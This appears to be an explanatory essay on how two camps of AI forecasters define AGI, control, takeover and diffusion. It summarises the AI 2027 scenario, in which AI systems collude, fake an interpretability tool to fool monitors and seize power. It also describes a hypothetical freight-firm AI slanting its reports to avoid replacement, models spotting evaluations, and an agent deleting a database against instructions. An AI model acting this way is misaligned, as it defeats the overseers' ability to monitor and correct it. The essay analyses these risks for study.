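Legg prefers a scale with three levels, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*. A minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. A full AGI can do everything human minds have done, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Artificial superintelligence goes beyond that. Legg would test a system for AGI on a large set of typical human tasks, then have teams of people search for weaknesses for months. If they found none, he would accept that the system had passed. He put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50 per cent.

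### A property of the machine or of the world around it

Hendrycks, Hassabis and Legg disagree about how much a system must be able to do to count as AGI, but they would all decide by examining the system. The fast-takeover camp thinks of AGI in the same way. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has an AI researcher better than any human while most of the world is still using older products. This scenario requires that such a system can exist in a laboratory before anyone outside has adopted it. Alexander's reply to the slow-diffusion argument also depends on this, since he expects AI companies to be the first to use their own systems.

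Narayanan and Kapoor like OpenAI's 2018 definition because the world would certainly be changed if AI outperformed people at most valuable work. But they say the definition describes the state of the world, not an AI system, so testing a system in isolation against it would be a category error. They give the example of a medical researcher, whose job includes running experiments on people. Society will not let AI systems run large medical experiments on people by themselves, so no system can do the job, however clever it is. They think most jobs contain similar obstacles.

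The example works well for medicine but less well for AI research, where one company builds the system, owns the computers on which the experiments run and decides what the system may do. Such a company needs hardly anyone's permission to hand its research over to the system. So each camp's idea of AGI suits the kind of work it thinks about most. Narayanan and Kapoor partly recognise this. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, some commentators called it AGI and others saw little improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor guessed that these people were picturing different fields of work, where the gap between what a model can do in general and what is useful on the job varies greatly.

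Narayanan and Kapoor describe generality without relying on the term "AGI". In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe progress in computing as a ladder. On each rung, a programmer needs less effort to get a computer to do a new task. For example, programmers once had to write out the rules for every task, and machine learning let them collect examples instead. Many people use "AGI" to mean a top rung where the computer does everything without further work. Narayanan and Kapoor think the effort has fallen in this way for translation and games, but not for work like driving.

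Some people would apply the term to something larger than one machine and smaller than society. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of AI agents that can do more together than any single model. On this view, a company could have AGI even if none of its models qualified when tested individually.

### A target that moves

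Narayanan and Kapoor add that what the economic definition requires will change over time. When a machine takes over a task, the task becomes cheap, and people move to work that machines cannot yet do. The work that counts as valuable therefore changes, and AGI becomes harder to reach.

A made-up economy shows how this could happen. Suppose that people do 100 kinds of task, each worth $1 million a year, and that a new AI system outperforms them at 60. That is most of the work by value, so the system meets OpenAI's definition. Competition then cuts the price of those 60 tasks by 90 per cent, to a total of $6 million. The people who used to do them find new kinds of work, worth $60 million, that they do better than the system. The other 40 tasks are still worth $40 million, so the economy is now worth $106 million, and the system outperforms people at only about 6 per cent of it. The same system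 therefore no longer meets the definition.

This argument depends on people finding new work that they do better than the system. If the system could learn the new jobs faster than people could, it would take those too, and the target would stop moving. The argument is therefore sound for AI that is good at a fixed list of tasks, but applying it to AI that learns as well as people do assumes the point in dispute.

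People also complain about goalposts in another sense. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the criteria for AGI keep shifting as machines master tasks that once seemed to need human intellect. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such shifts, and compare AI researchers to climbers who reach what looked like the summit and find a higher one behind it. For decades, researchers treated the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, as a sign that a machine would be humanlike in other ways. Language models can now arguably pass it, but passing turned out to show much less than researchers had hoped. Here people learned that they had chosen a poor test, whereas in the made-up economy the test stayed the same and the world changed.

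### Why nobody might know, even afterwards

The engineers of the Manhattan Project could be sure when they had succeeded, because an atomic bomb explodes. Many people expect AGI to be equally obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people may never know whether someone has built it. They sort the definitions by what one would have to examine, and find a fault in each group:

- Some definitions concern a system's impact on the world. These capture what people care about, but nobody can check them when a company releases the system. No laboratory can imitate the whole economy, so the only way to find out is to wait while businesses and institutions adopt it.
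- Others concern its internals, such as whether it understands, reasons and plans as people do. Nobody can observe these directly, so researchers fall back on behaviour, and a system may behave in the right way without the expected internals.
- The most common definitions concern behaviour in controlled tests. These are easy to check, but developers can aim at the test, and a high score doesn't show that the system is useful at work.

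Tests therefore give an answer too early, while waiting for AGI's effects gives one too late. By the time the effects are visible, they will also have other causes, since firms will have redesigned their work and governments will have changed their laws. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that people could meaningfully call a system AGI only in retrospect. A few months later, in a guide in AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that we might not know even then, partly because the concept is too imprecise.

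AI companies have strong financial reasons to declare that they have built AGI, and Narayanan and Kapoor think such a declaration should not change anyone's plans. They do want early warning of recursive self-improvement, which they accept could matter. But they point out that a system might count as AGI and be nowhere near improving itself, or might be close to improving itself without counting as AGI.

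Their conclusion depends more than it may seem to on AI spreading slowly. If businesses take decades to absorb AI, it won't overtake people in any particular year, and there may be no good answer to when AGI arrived. But if a system appeared in 2029 that could learn any desk job in a day, and companies were using it everywhere by 2031, few people would doubt that AGI had arrived. Someone in the fast-takeover camp can therefore accept that AGI would be hard to recognise if AI spread slowly, but deny that it will.

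### Humans in the cloud

The joint statement in Asterisk avoided many of these difficulties by fixing one meaning. Its six authors said that people mean different things by "strong AGI", which had caused substantial confusion. They used the term to mean something like "humans in the cloud": AI systems that learn, adapt, handle new situations, work on their own and coordinate with one another at least as well as top humans. This is much closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal one.

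The most important part of this definition is learning. Before strong AGI, a person who loses a task to a machine can probably switch to another. Likewise, when AI automates one part of the research at an AI company, another part becomes the bottleneck, so research speeds up, but not dramatically. Neither holds with strong AGI, because the system is at least as good as a person at learning the next task. The made-up economy would have no new jobs in which people could keep their lead. The definition therefore stays fixed even as people take up new work, which is why both camps could agree that AI is broadly normal before strong AGI and not normal at all if strong AGI arrives within the next decade.

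This agreement committed Narayanan and Kapoor to saying what would count against their view, even though it nearly follows from the definition and they could sign it without thinking strong AGI at all likely. It also let both camps make some modest predictions without arguing over what "AGI" means. For example, none of the six would be very surprised if AI systems at the end of 2029 still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. With "AGI" undefined, one reader might take this to mean that AGI was far away, while another might reply that it had already arrived but couldn't reliably book flights.

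The definition did not settle what AGI is a property of. In the same statement, Narayanan and Kapoor repeat that strong AGI, like any other notion of it, is a joint property of a system and its environment. The wording allows for both views, because the two sides agree on what follows if strong AGI is "developed and deployed" within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor think development and deployment can hardly be separated, since a system could only become that capable through long contact with the real world. *AI 2027* treats the period between a system's development and its release as the dangerous one. All six authors agree in the statement that rapid improvement in secret could be catastrophic, and they want news of AI capabilities and safety incidents to get out of the companies quickly. But they still disagree about whether AI that improves itself inside a company could reach strong AGI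 without more data from outside.

The word "can" raises a similar problem. Strong AGI can do virtually everything that humans can do. Suppose a system knows how to run a clinical trial as well as the best medical researcher, but no hospital will let it. *AI 2027* would presumably say that the system can do the job but is not allowed to. Narayanan and Kapoor treat permission as part of the ability.

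The *AI 2027* camp also has a reservation about where the agreed definition draws the line. They expect AI to stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, especially if it matches top humans in most jobs for a long period before doing so in nearly all of them. They would therefore already expect to see trouble by the time AI met the definition.

### Is the agreement on the word an illusion?

Most people who use "AGI" don't define it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the term is so familiar that people assume they share an understanding of it and a set of goals. The paper calls this the illusion of consensus. It finds the same problem in the word "general", which may refer to the number of tasks a system can do, whether it can be trained for any task, or how well it handles tasks unlike those in its training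 data. Most papers that rely on the idea don't specify which sense applies.

Two leaders of the same company, Hassabis and Legg, provide an example. In October 2026, Hassabis said that he expected AGI within two to three years, in 2028 or 2029. Legg's estimate for minimal AGI sounds similar. But Hassabis requires AGI to have the full range of human abilities. Legg calls that full AGI, and The Decoder reports that he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI, which would mean between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrived in 2028. Unless Legg has since shortened this gap, the two men seem to agree about the date because they are talking about different events.

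Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think some disputed terms are acceptable. Some scholars consider arguments about what "privacy" means healthy, for example, because they let the idea adapt to new technology. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that disagreements over AGI, which are often about values, stay hidden. OpenAI's definition, for instance, treats economic value as the measure of success in AI research, a standard many people would reject if it were put to them directly. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to replace AGI as the field's overall goal with many specific goals.

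This advice is about what researchers should aim for, and a forecaster could accept it and still need a word for very capable AI. Alexander defends such words in his reply for the AI Futures Project. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected that intelligence is not well defined, especially across species, and cannot be measured on a single scale. Alexander responds by citing *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a half-serious 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues that uses arguments of the same form to conclude that no machine could ever be larger than a human.

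A joke version of the argument holds that size isn't well defined either. A snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another. If size means weight, a hot air balloon might have a negative size, and if it means mass, a black hole a millimetre across could be as large as a planet. Yet people can still say that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. Alexander says there may likewise be no answer to whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and nobody could make good predictions about Mozart or tree shrews without knowing this.

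Alexander is right that a vague word can have clear cases. If an AI system were as far beyond people as Mozart was beyond a tree shrew, it would be pointless to argue about definitions. But he was defending "superintelligence", and the analogy helps "AGI" much less, because most definitions place AGI close to human level, where the hard cases are. Forecasting the year AGI will arrive is like forecasting the year a growing snake will become larger than a man. Different measures could give answers that are years apart.

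The analogy also assumes that intelligence, like size, is a property of the thing itself. A jumbo jet is as large in a hangar as it is in the air. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the ability to do people's work also depends on outside conditions, just as a jet needs a runway and permission to land to carry passengers to Paris. Alexander's examples do not address this objection, though he could reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would find ways to create the conditions it needs.

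### One system, three verdicts

VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes ten days in November 2026 in which AI systems helped to produce, among other results, a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open for 167 years. Human researchers still set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and interpreted the results. Whether a general-purpose model this capable, with internet access and the ability to run programs, would count as AGI depends heavily on the definition.

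The model is an AGI by a loose test of behaviour. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor imagined a very similar system, a more competent version of o3 that could find any web page it needed and download and run code. If asked to play chess, it would download a chess program and use it to win. They wrote that such a system would arguably be AGI, since many definitions require only that it outperform humans at a wide variety of tasks. The case for calling a model AGI is stronger if it can also help to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

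The model probably is not AGI by the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues. The proof would not raise its score, because GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics in 2025. The model would also need full marks for abilities that most people never think about, such as remembering next week what someone told it today. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute's directors, including Hassabis and Legg, wrote in September that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, though they expected developers to close these gaps soon. Legg said at the time that it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived.

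As Narayanan and Kapoor read OpenAI's definition, nobody can determine whether the model is AGI by studying the model. Even in mathematics, where it is strongest, people were still doing part of the job in November, and the proof alone cannot show whether their help was necessary. The definition also covers most other paid work, including work in hospitals and law firms where a mistake can ruin someone's life. We would learn whether the model outperforms people at that work only after employers redesigned the jobs around it, regulators allowed it, and the results came in.

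## What does each camp mean by "control" and "takeover"?

Employers and regulators can refuse to let a capable AI system do a job only as long as somebody controls it. Both camps want people to stay in control, but the normal-technology camp mostly means preventing mistakes, while the fast-takeover camp means holding back an opponent. This difference also affects the word "takeover", which the fast-takeover camp relies on and the normal-technology camp hardly needs.

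### Control as everyday work

Narayanan and Kapoor regard control as something people already do with powerful machines. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they complain that discussions of AI control concentrate on two extremes. One is alignment, which means giving a system aims that match its developers' and users' intentions, then leaving safety decisions to it. The other is having a person approve every decision. They expect little from either. Approving everything loses most of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving decisions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins.

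Most of the methods they favour lie between these extremes and come from older fields:

- Auditors check, before release and at intervals afterwards, how well a system meets its stated goals.
- Monitors watch it in use, so that a person can step in when it behaves unexpectedly.
- Fail-safes put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a set limit.
- Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to what its task requires.
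- Designers can make a system's actions reversible.

Some tasks, such as parts of running a nuclear reactor, are too fast for people. Engineers build a narrow automatic tool for those parts, and people keep control of the plant.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of control in this sense. They point out that factory work has already shifted from manual labour to programming robots, watching assembly lines and checking quality. They expect market forces to drive most of the change, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. In their guide in AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that achieving control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". This confidence depends on their stated premise that AI systems will not be much more capable than people with AI to help them.

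### Control against an adversary

Alexander agrees that auditing and monitoring belong in any safety plan. In his reply for the AI Futures Project, he says they suit the early stage, when AI is close to human level, and are valuable because they buy time for something better. He explains why with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and not-Mossad. A good password will probably stop not-Mossad, but nothing will stop Mossad.

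On Alexander's account, ordinary computer security works because defenders can make some simplifying assumptions. They know who is on their side, since tools such as spam filters aren't secretly working against them. Their enemies won't spend as much on one victim as a government could. Hackers can't overturn the laws against hacking, even if they evade the police. A hostile superintelligence would violate all these assumptions. Spy agencies can't rely on them either, so they also work hard to make sure their own staff aren't secretly serving the other side. Alexander sees this vetting as the equivalent of alignment.

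The race ending of *AI 2027* shows what he has in mind. OpenBrain never removes its controls, but they stop working. It uses Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 to monitor their successor, Agent-5, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are obsolete and Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5. Agent-5 also designed much of the monitoring system and built a fake tool for reading its own thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test case but otherwise falsely reports that the thoughts are harmless.

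Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They argue that defenders have advantages over a deceptive system because they can examine its internals, which no spy agency can do with an employee, and use AI to help detect deception. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* partly supports their view. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, questions the copies separately and catches them in contradictory lies. The replacement, Safer-1, still has the wrong aims, but it has to reason in English that people can read, so it can't plot unnoticed. This gives the company time to build an aligned successor.

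Control therefore works in one ending and fails in the other, and much depends on whether people or the suspect system built the inspection tools. "AI control" is also the name of a branch of technical research on how to use models safely even if they are trying to evade their overseers.

### A sentence that both sides signed

In their joint statement in Asterisk, the two sides agree that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also want "mechanisms for controlling AI systems that will work even without solving the alignment problem".

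They draw different conclusions from this. Narayanan and Kapoor think that alignment is helpful but that other mechanisms will also help manage the effects of AI. Taken with their guide, this suggests that those mechanisms could manage most of the effects for as long as anyone can foresee. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree about weaker systems, but they expect the mechanisms to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. They therefore read the sentence as describing a way to buy time, and consider it extremely important to solve alignment for strong AGI.

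The wording allows both readings because it says what people should develop, but not whether they will succeed or how capable a system the mechanisms could control. Adding "including strong AGI" would probably have divided the signatories. The statement also says that people should not give AI systems enough power to cause a catastrophe if misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor see power mainly as something people grant, so for them this covers most of the danger. In *AI 2027*, people grant much of it, but Agent-5 gets their consent by deceiving them.

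"Control" can also mean control by AI. All six signatories say that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. The three *AI 2027* authors, who worry more about a takeover, add in a footnote in Asterisk that it may make sense to hand over important decisions later, once people have rigorously shown the systems to be aligned or adequately controlled. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them.

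### What diplomats and expert panels mean

Diplomats use "control" more loosely. In China's account of the November 2026 talks between Presidents Trump and Xi, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Xi made this appeal in Shenzhen, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

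People can be "involved" in an AI's decisions without controlling them. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, officials are still approving Agent-5's high-level decisions in mid-2028, long after they have lost any real power to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay, but they give human approval as an example of a control that can become a formality.

In September 2026 the White House said that Trump and Xi would also use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Taken literally, this makes superintelligence the thing to keep under human control. Alexander expects ordinary controls to fail against superintelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual concept of it is incoherent.

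Expert panels have tried to define loss of control more exactly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the term to scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". As Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues point out in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (2025), this left it unclear whether the term covered scenarios in which recovery was possible but very costly, which the 2026 definition includes.

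According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such a scenario could occur only if a system can undermine human control, it tends to use that ability, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. Alignment addresses the tendency, while Narayanan and Kapoor's audits and limited permissions mostly address the opportunity. A footnote in the report restricts the discussion to active loss of control and excludes passive loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that they gradually lose control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both as loss of control.

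Whether people have already lost control of an AI system can depend on how "loss of control" is defined. Stix and colleagues describe a coding system that wiped a company's entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. This incident arguably qualifies under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It doesn't qualify under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because people regained control easily.

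Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most writers on the subject never define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising. Their definition is about getting what we want, whereas most others are about restraining a machine. It implies that people can lose control without AI gaining any. For example, courts could lose control of their own work if AI-generated fake evidence swamped them. It also implies that a claim about control is incomplete unless it specifies who is in control and at what level.

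### Who takes over?

People use "takeover" for at least three different outcomes. One is the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which an AI system deliberately seizes power. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. By December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup, but it holds back because people might still shut it down. Instead, it becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials and trades favours. The American and Chinese militaries each give AI a larger role out of fear of the other. In 2029, the two countries agree to replace their AI systems with a joint one, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the aims of both AI systems. It kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

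The chapter about 2030 is titled "Takeover", but people lose control much earlier in the story. December 2027 was probably the last month in which they had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. For about the next two years, the AI makes most of its gains with official permission.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how humans could lose influence without anyone seizing it. They argue that this could follow from existing trends and incentives, without a sudden jump in capability or an openly hostile AI. For example, a state that collected most of its taxes from AI companies would depend less on its citizens' work, and might therefore give less weight to what they wanted. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies such a loss as unintentional and involving many AI systems, with no single defining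 event. In the pathway it traces, AI pushes people out of paid work until they cannot afford what they need to survive.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while people lose influence. The assumption needs defending, because mass unemployment might lead to unrest or a financial crash that slowed AI down. But even if progress stopped, people wouldn't automatically recover the influence they had lost.

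The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* raises the possibility that people use AI to seize power. Once OpenBrain's systems are on track to follow orders, some of the executives and officials in charge fantasise about ruling the world. A small group could secretly write its own instructions into the systems, which would appear to serve everyone while working for that group. The oversight committee responds by letting each member read the logs of the others' conversations with the AI.

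| Kind of takeover | Who gains power? | Does anyone intend it? | Would obedient AI prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure by AI | An AI system | Yes, the AI system | Yes |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Perhaps nobody in particular | No | Not by itself |
| Seizure by people | A small group | Yes, the group | No, it would make it easier |

Speed does not distinguish these outcomes well. Agent-5 entrenches its power gradually and mostly follows the rules, so for a time its takeover would look much like the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The main difference is that Agent-5 is pursuing a plan. Technical control does not protect against a seizure of power by people, because the plotters need obedient systems. In the title of the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario with several leading AI companies, "control" instead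 means power over others. Controlling AI is therefore a different task from preventing AI from competing for control.

### Power and intelligence

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a path to catastrophe in which greater capability gives AI systems more power, and greater power leads to loss of control. By power they mean the ability to modify one's environment. They think power is what matters and intelligence is a distraction. Modern people have much the same biology as their ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have more knowledge and better tools.

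They accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, so they want to break the link between capability and power. In their view, the other camp is pessimistic about doing this and therefore focuses on ensuring that powerful systems don't act against human interests.

To seize power, an AI system would have to start out capable but not very powerful, and then acquire power against people's wishes. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that organisations would let this happen, because a system has to prove reliable in less important decisions before it makes important ones. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with more important tasks.

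They also reject the idea of AI "as an agent in determining its future", so they explain possible disasters through the actions of people and institutions. For example, they consider an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data. They agree this could happen but think the bigger problem would be the concentration of so much power in one place. Their approach easily covers a seizure of power by people, and they say they worry more about people using AI for their own ends. They also take slow, cumulative harm seriously, though they blame the current path of capitalism and think the harm is unlikely to threaten human survival. They don't rule out a seizure of power by AI, but they call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

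Alexander isn't sure how much depends on the choice between "power" and "intelligence". In his reply for the AI Futures Project, he borrows another joke from the paper on super-sized machines, about the idea that people with AI will keep up with AI. The joke is that a person standing on top of a train is in some sense larger than the train. But Narayanan and Kapoor are talking about people who steer, unlike a passenger on the roof, so the question is whether people would still be steering.

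The paperclip example shows the camps' disagreement most clearly. Narayanan and Kapoor think that making systems earn trust keeps power away from dangerous ones, but Agent-5 does excellent work to earn trust so that it can gain power. Testing would eliminate a clumsy or reckless system, but not one that recognised tests and was patient enough to pass them. There is some evidence for part of this worry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that models regularly identified evaluation prompts as tests, though it judged their relevant abilities still too weak to cause a loss of control. The finding doesn't show that a model could behave well for years in pursuit of a hidden aim.

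### Takeoff, and two meanings of "gradual"

Takeoff is the speed at which AI capabilities grow, regardless of who ends up with power. Both endings of *AI 2027* have a fast takeoff, but AI seizes power in only one of them. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe does not require a fast takeoff.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff and expect gradual progress. In his reply, Alexander accepts that progress will be continuous but expects it to be very fast.

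Continuity is a weak requirement. A quantity changes continuously if its change over a short enough time is as small as one likes. Suppose that a single number, C, could measure AI capability, and that it doubled every d months from a starting value C₀:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/d)

If the doubling time d is 12 months, capability doubles in a year. If d is one month, capability grows 4,096-fold in a year, and neither curve has a jump. Alexander's camp also considers superexponential growth, in which the doubling time itself shrinks. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, ten doublings take just under 24 months and multiply capability by 1,024. The tenth takes about 17 hours. No real process could follow this curve forever, but self-improvement doesn't suddenly begin at any point on it.

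Narayanan and Kapoor mean more than this by "gradual". In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they ask whether progress will be "gradual, allowing people and institutions to adapt", which compares the speed of AI progress with the speed of their response. A legislature that needed a year to write a rule could roughly keep up with a yearly doubling. If it began after the first doubling on the accelerating curve, capability would grow at least 512-fold before it finished.

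So Alexander can accept that progress will be continuous and still deny that it will be gradual in the sense that matters for policy. The camps also apply "gradual" to different things, Alexander to capability and Narayanan and Kapoor mainly to effects on society.

### A company that only its board can stop

A company can have control of an AI system in one sense and not in another. In an imaginary example, a freight firm hands nearly all its decisions to an AI system, which sets prices, plans routes, signs contracts and hires the few people the firm still needs. The board keeps the legal right to switch the system off at any time, and meets once a month to read a report that the system writes. Profits rise, but after three years nobody at the firm can plan routes without the system, and switching it off for more than two days would drive away the main customers.

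| Sense of control | Does the board still have it? |
|---|---|
| A person has the final say | Yes |
| People can shut the system down | Yes, but at a ruinous cost |
| People audit, monitor and limit the system | Mostly not, since it reports on itself |
| People could hold back a system working against them | Unknown |
| People set goals and achieve them | Perhaps, for the largest goals |

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably call this a badly run firm. It could repair much of the damage with outside auditors, limits on the system's spending, and a few employees who could plan routes in an emergency. They expect the risks of giving up this much control to deter firms. But in this example profits rose, so the board got no warning from the market.

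By the standard of Chin and colleagues, whether the board has control depends on the level of decision. If the board can decide to stop carrying coal and see this happen within a year, it still controls the firm's direction, although it has lost control of routes and prices. If it only ever approves what the report recommends, it no longer sets goals and retains only the right to switch off the system.

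Most people would not call this a takeover. Customers can use another freight firm, and regulators can intervene. But if banks, newspapers and ministries all worked the same way, people could lose the kind of influence that concerns Kulveit and colleagues, even though every board kept its legal rights.

Now suppose the system has been slanting its reports so that the board never considers replacing it. The board sees the same profits and reads an equally reassuring report, but it is in much the same position as OpenBrain's oversight committee. To learn more, it could switch the system off in one region for a weekend. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably welcome this drill, because it would show whether the firm could cope without the system and encourage it to keep people with the right skills. Alexander would presumably reply that the drill showed little about the system's aims, because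 a capable schemer would shut down without complaint and wait to be switched back on.

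## What does each camp mean by "diffusion"?

The freight firm in the last example had already handed its decisions to AI. The question of diffusion is how soon real organisations will do the same, and the two camps disagree even about how much diffusion has happened so far. In their guide in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor call the debate "surreal" because each side seems to grow more certain of its reading as evidence accumulates.

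The term comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) drew on studies of how Iowa farmers took up hybrid seed corn. Rogers defined diffusion as the process by which an innovation spreads over time, through certain communication channels, among the members of a social system. The number of adopters usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. Rogers sorted adopters by how far they were from the average date of adoption. He called the 2.5 per cent who were more than two standard deviations early "innovators", followed by the early adopters (13.5 per cent), the early and late majorities (34 per cent each) and the laggards (16 per cent). He defined adoption as a decision to make full use of the innovation, so a farmer who sowed a few trial rows had not yet adopted the seed.

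Narayanan and Kapoor mostly look at the middle of this curve, where the majority change how they work, while the fast-takeover camp looks at its far left end. In trade policy, "diffusion" instead means the spread of chips and models between countries.

### Four stages and one rule

Narayanan and Kapoor adapted their four stages (invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion) from Rogers's theory. For a World Bank conference, Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides with the same title as the essay, gave each stage an example and a way to measure it:

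| Stage | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test whether a product helps people at work |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators |

The slides treat early adoption and adaptation as two halves of diffusion, while the essay lists adoption and diffusion separately. In both versions, a survey that counts users measures only the earlier part of the process.

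This is why Narayanan and Kapoor hold that deployment is not diffusion. A company can add a new capability to a chatbot overnight and give hundreds of millions of people access to it. They want to know how many of those people use it, for how long and for what. Their best example is ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI released them, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on any given day.

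The same example is also awkward for them. GPT-5 came with a switcher that picks the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. Users didn't have to learn anything, because OpenAI removed the obstacle by changing the product. Some barriers to diffusion are therefore much easier to remove than others.

Electrification shows why they expect the later barriers to last. The economic historian Paul David studied why American factories gained so little from electricity for so long. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts connected the shaft to the machines. Many owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. The large gains came when owners gave machines their own motors and could arrange the machines in the order of the work. As Narayanan and Kapoor recount in their essay for the Knight First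 Amendment Institute, this also required new ways of organising work and controlling production, which firms could develop only by experiment. Workers had more autonomy in the new factories, so owners had to hire and train them differently. A survey asking owners whether they used electricity would have counted both kinds of factory as adopters.

### Whose adoption counts?

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow diffusion comes from decisions where mistakes hurt people. For an earlier paper, they and their colleagues collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A more complex tool, from the medical records company Epic, shows why institutions are wary. It predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction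 to infection, and looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, says that these examples describe the most conservative adopters, while the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. To install a sepsis predictor, a hospital had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the software to its records and train its staff, whereas a doctor who wants a second look at a treatment plan can type it into a chatbot. Alexander, himself a doctor, says that he and growing numbers of his colleagues do this regularly. On this account, AI has reached medicine through individual doctors, without hospitals having to adopt it.

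He also argues that only AI laboratories, governments and armed forces matter much in *AI 2027*, which makes most of the economy irrelevant to his camp's thesis. As evidence that these groups are moving quickly, he cites a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. His other evidence is $800 million of contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in mid-2025, over a year before the equivalent event in the scenario. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's rule, however, these contracts do not yet count as diffusion.

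How long diffusion takes can depend heavily on which adopters are counted. Suppose 99 organisations each need 20 years to reorganise around AI, and one AI laboratory needs six months. The average is 19.8 years, which matters to someone who thinks AI changes society by changing many organisations. But the average is irrelevant if the laboratory can build something in the meantime that overpowers or persuades the other 99.

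Slow uptake in hospitals is therefore evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor, because they are predicting how society will change, and hospitals are part of society. It also counts against Alexander's first argument, in which he says doctors are adopting AI quickly. But it doesn't affect his second argument, which would hold even if no hospital used AI. He doesn't clearly separate the two, so it is hard to tell which adoption figures would change his mind.

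### Forty per cent of adults, a few per cent of hours

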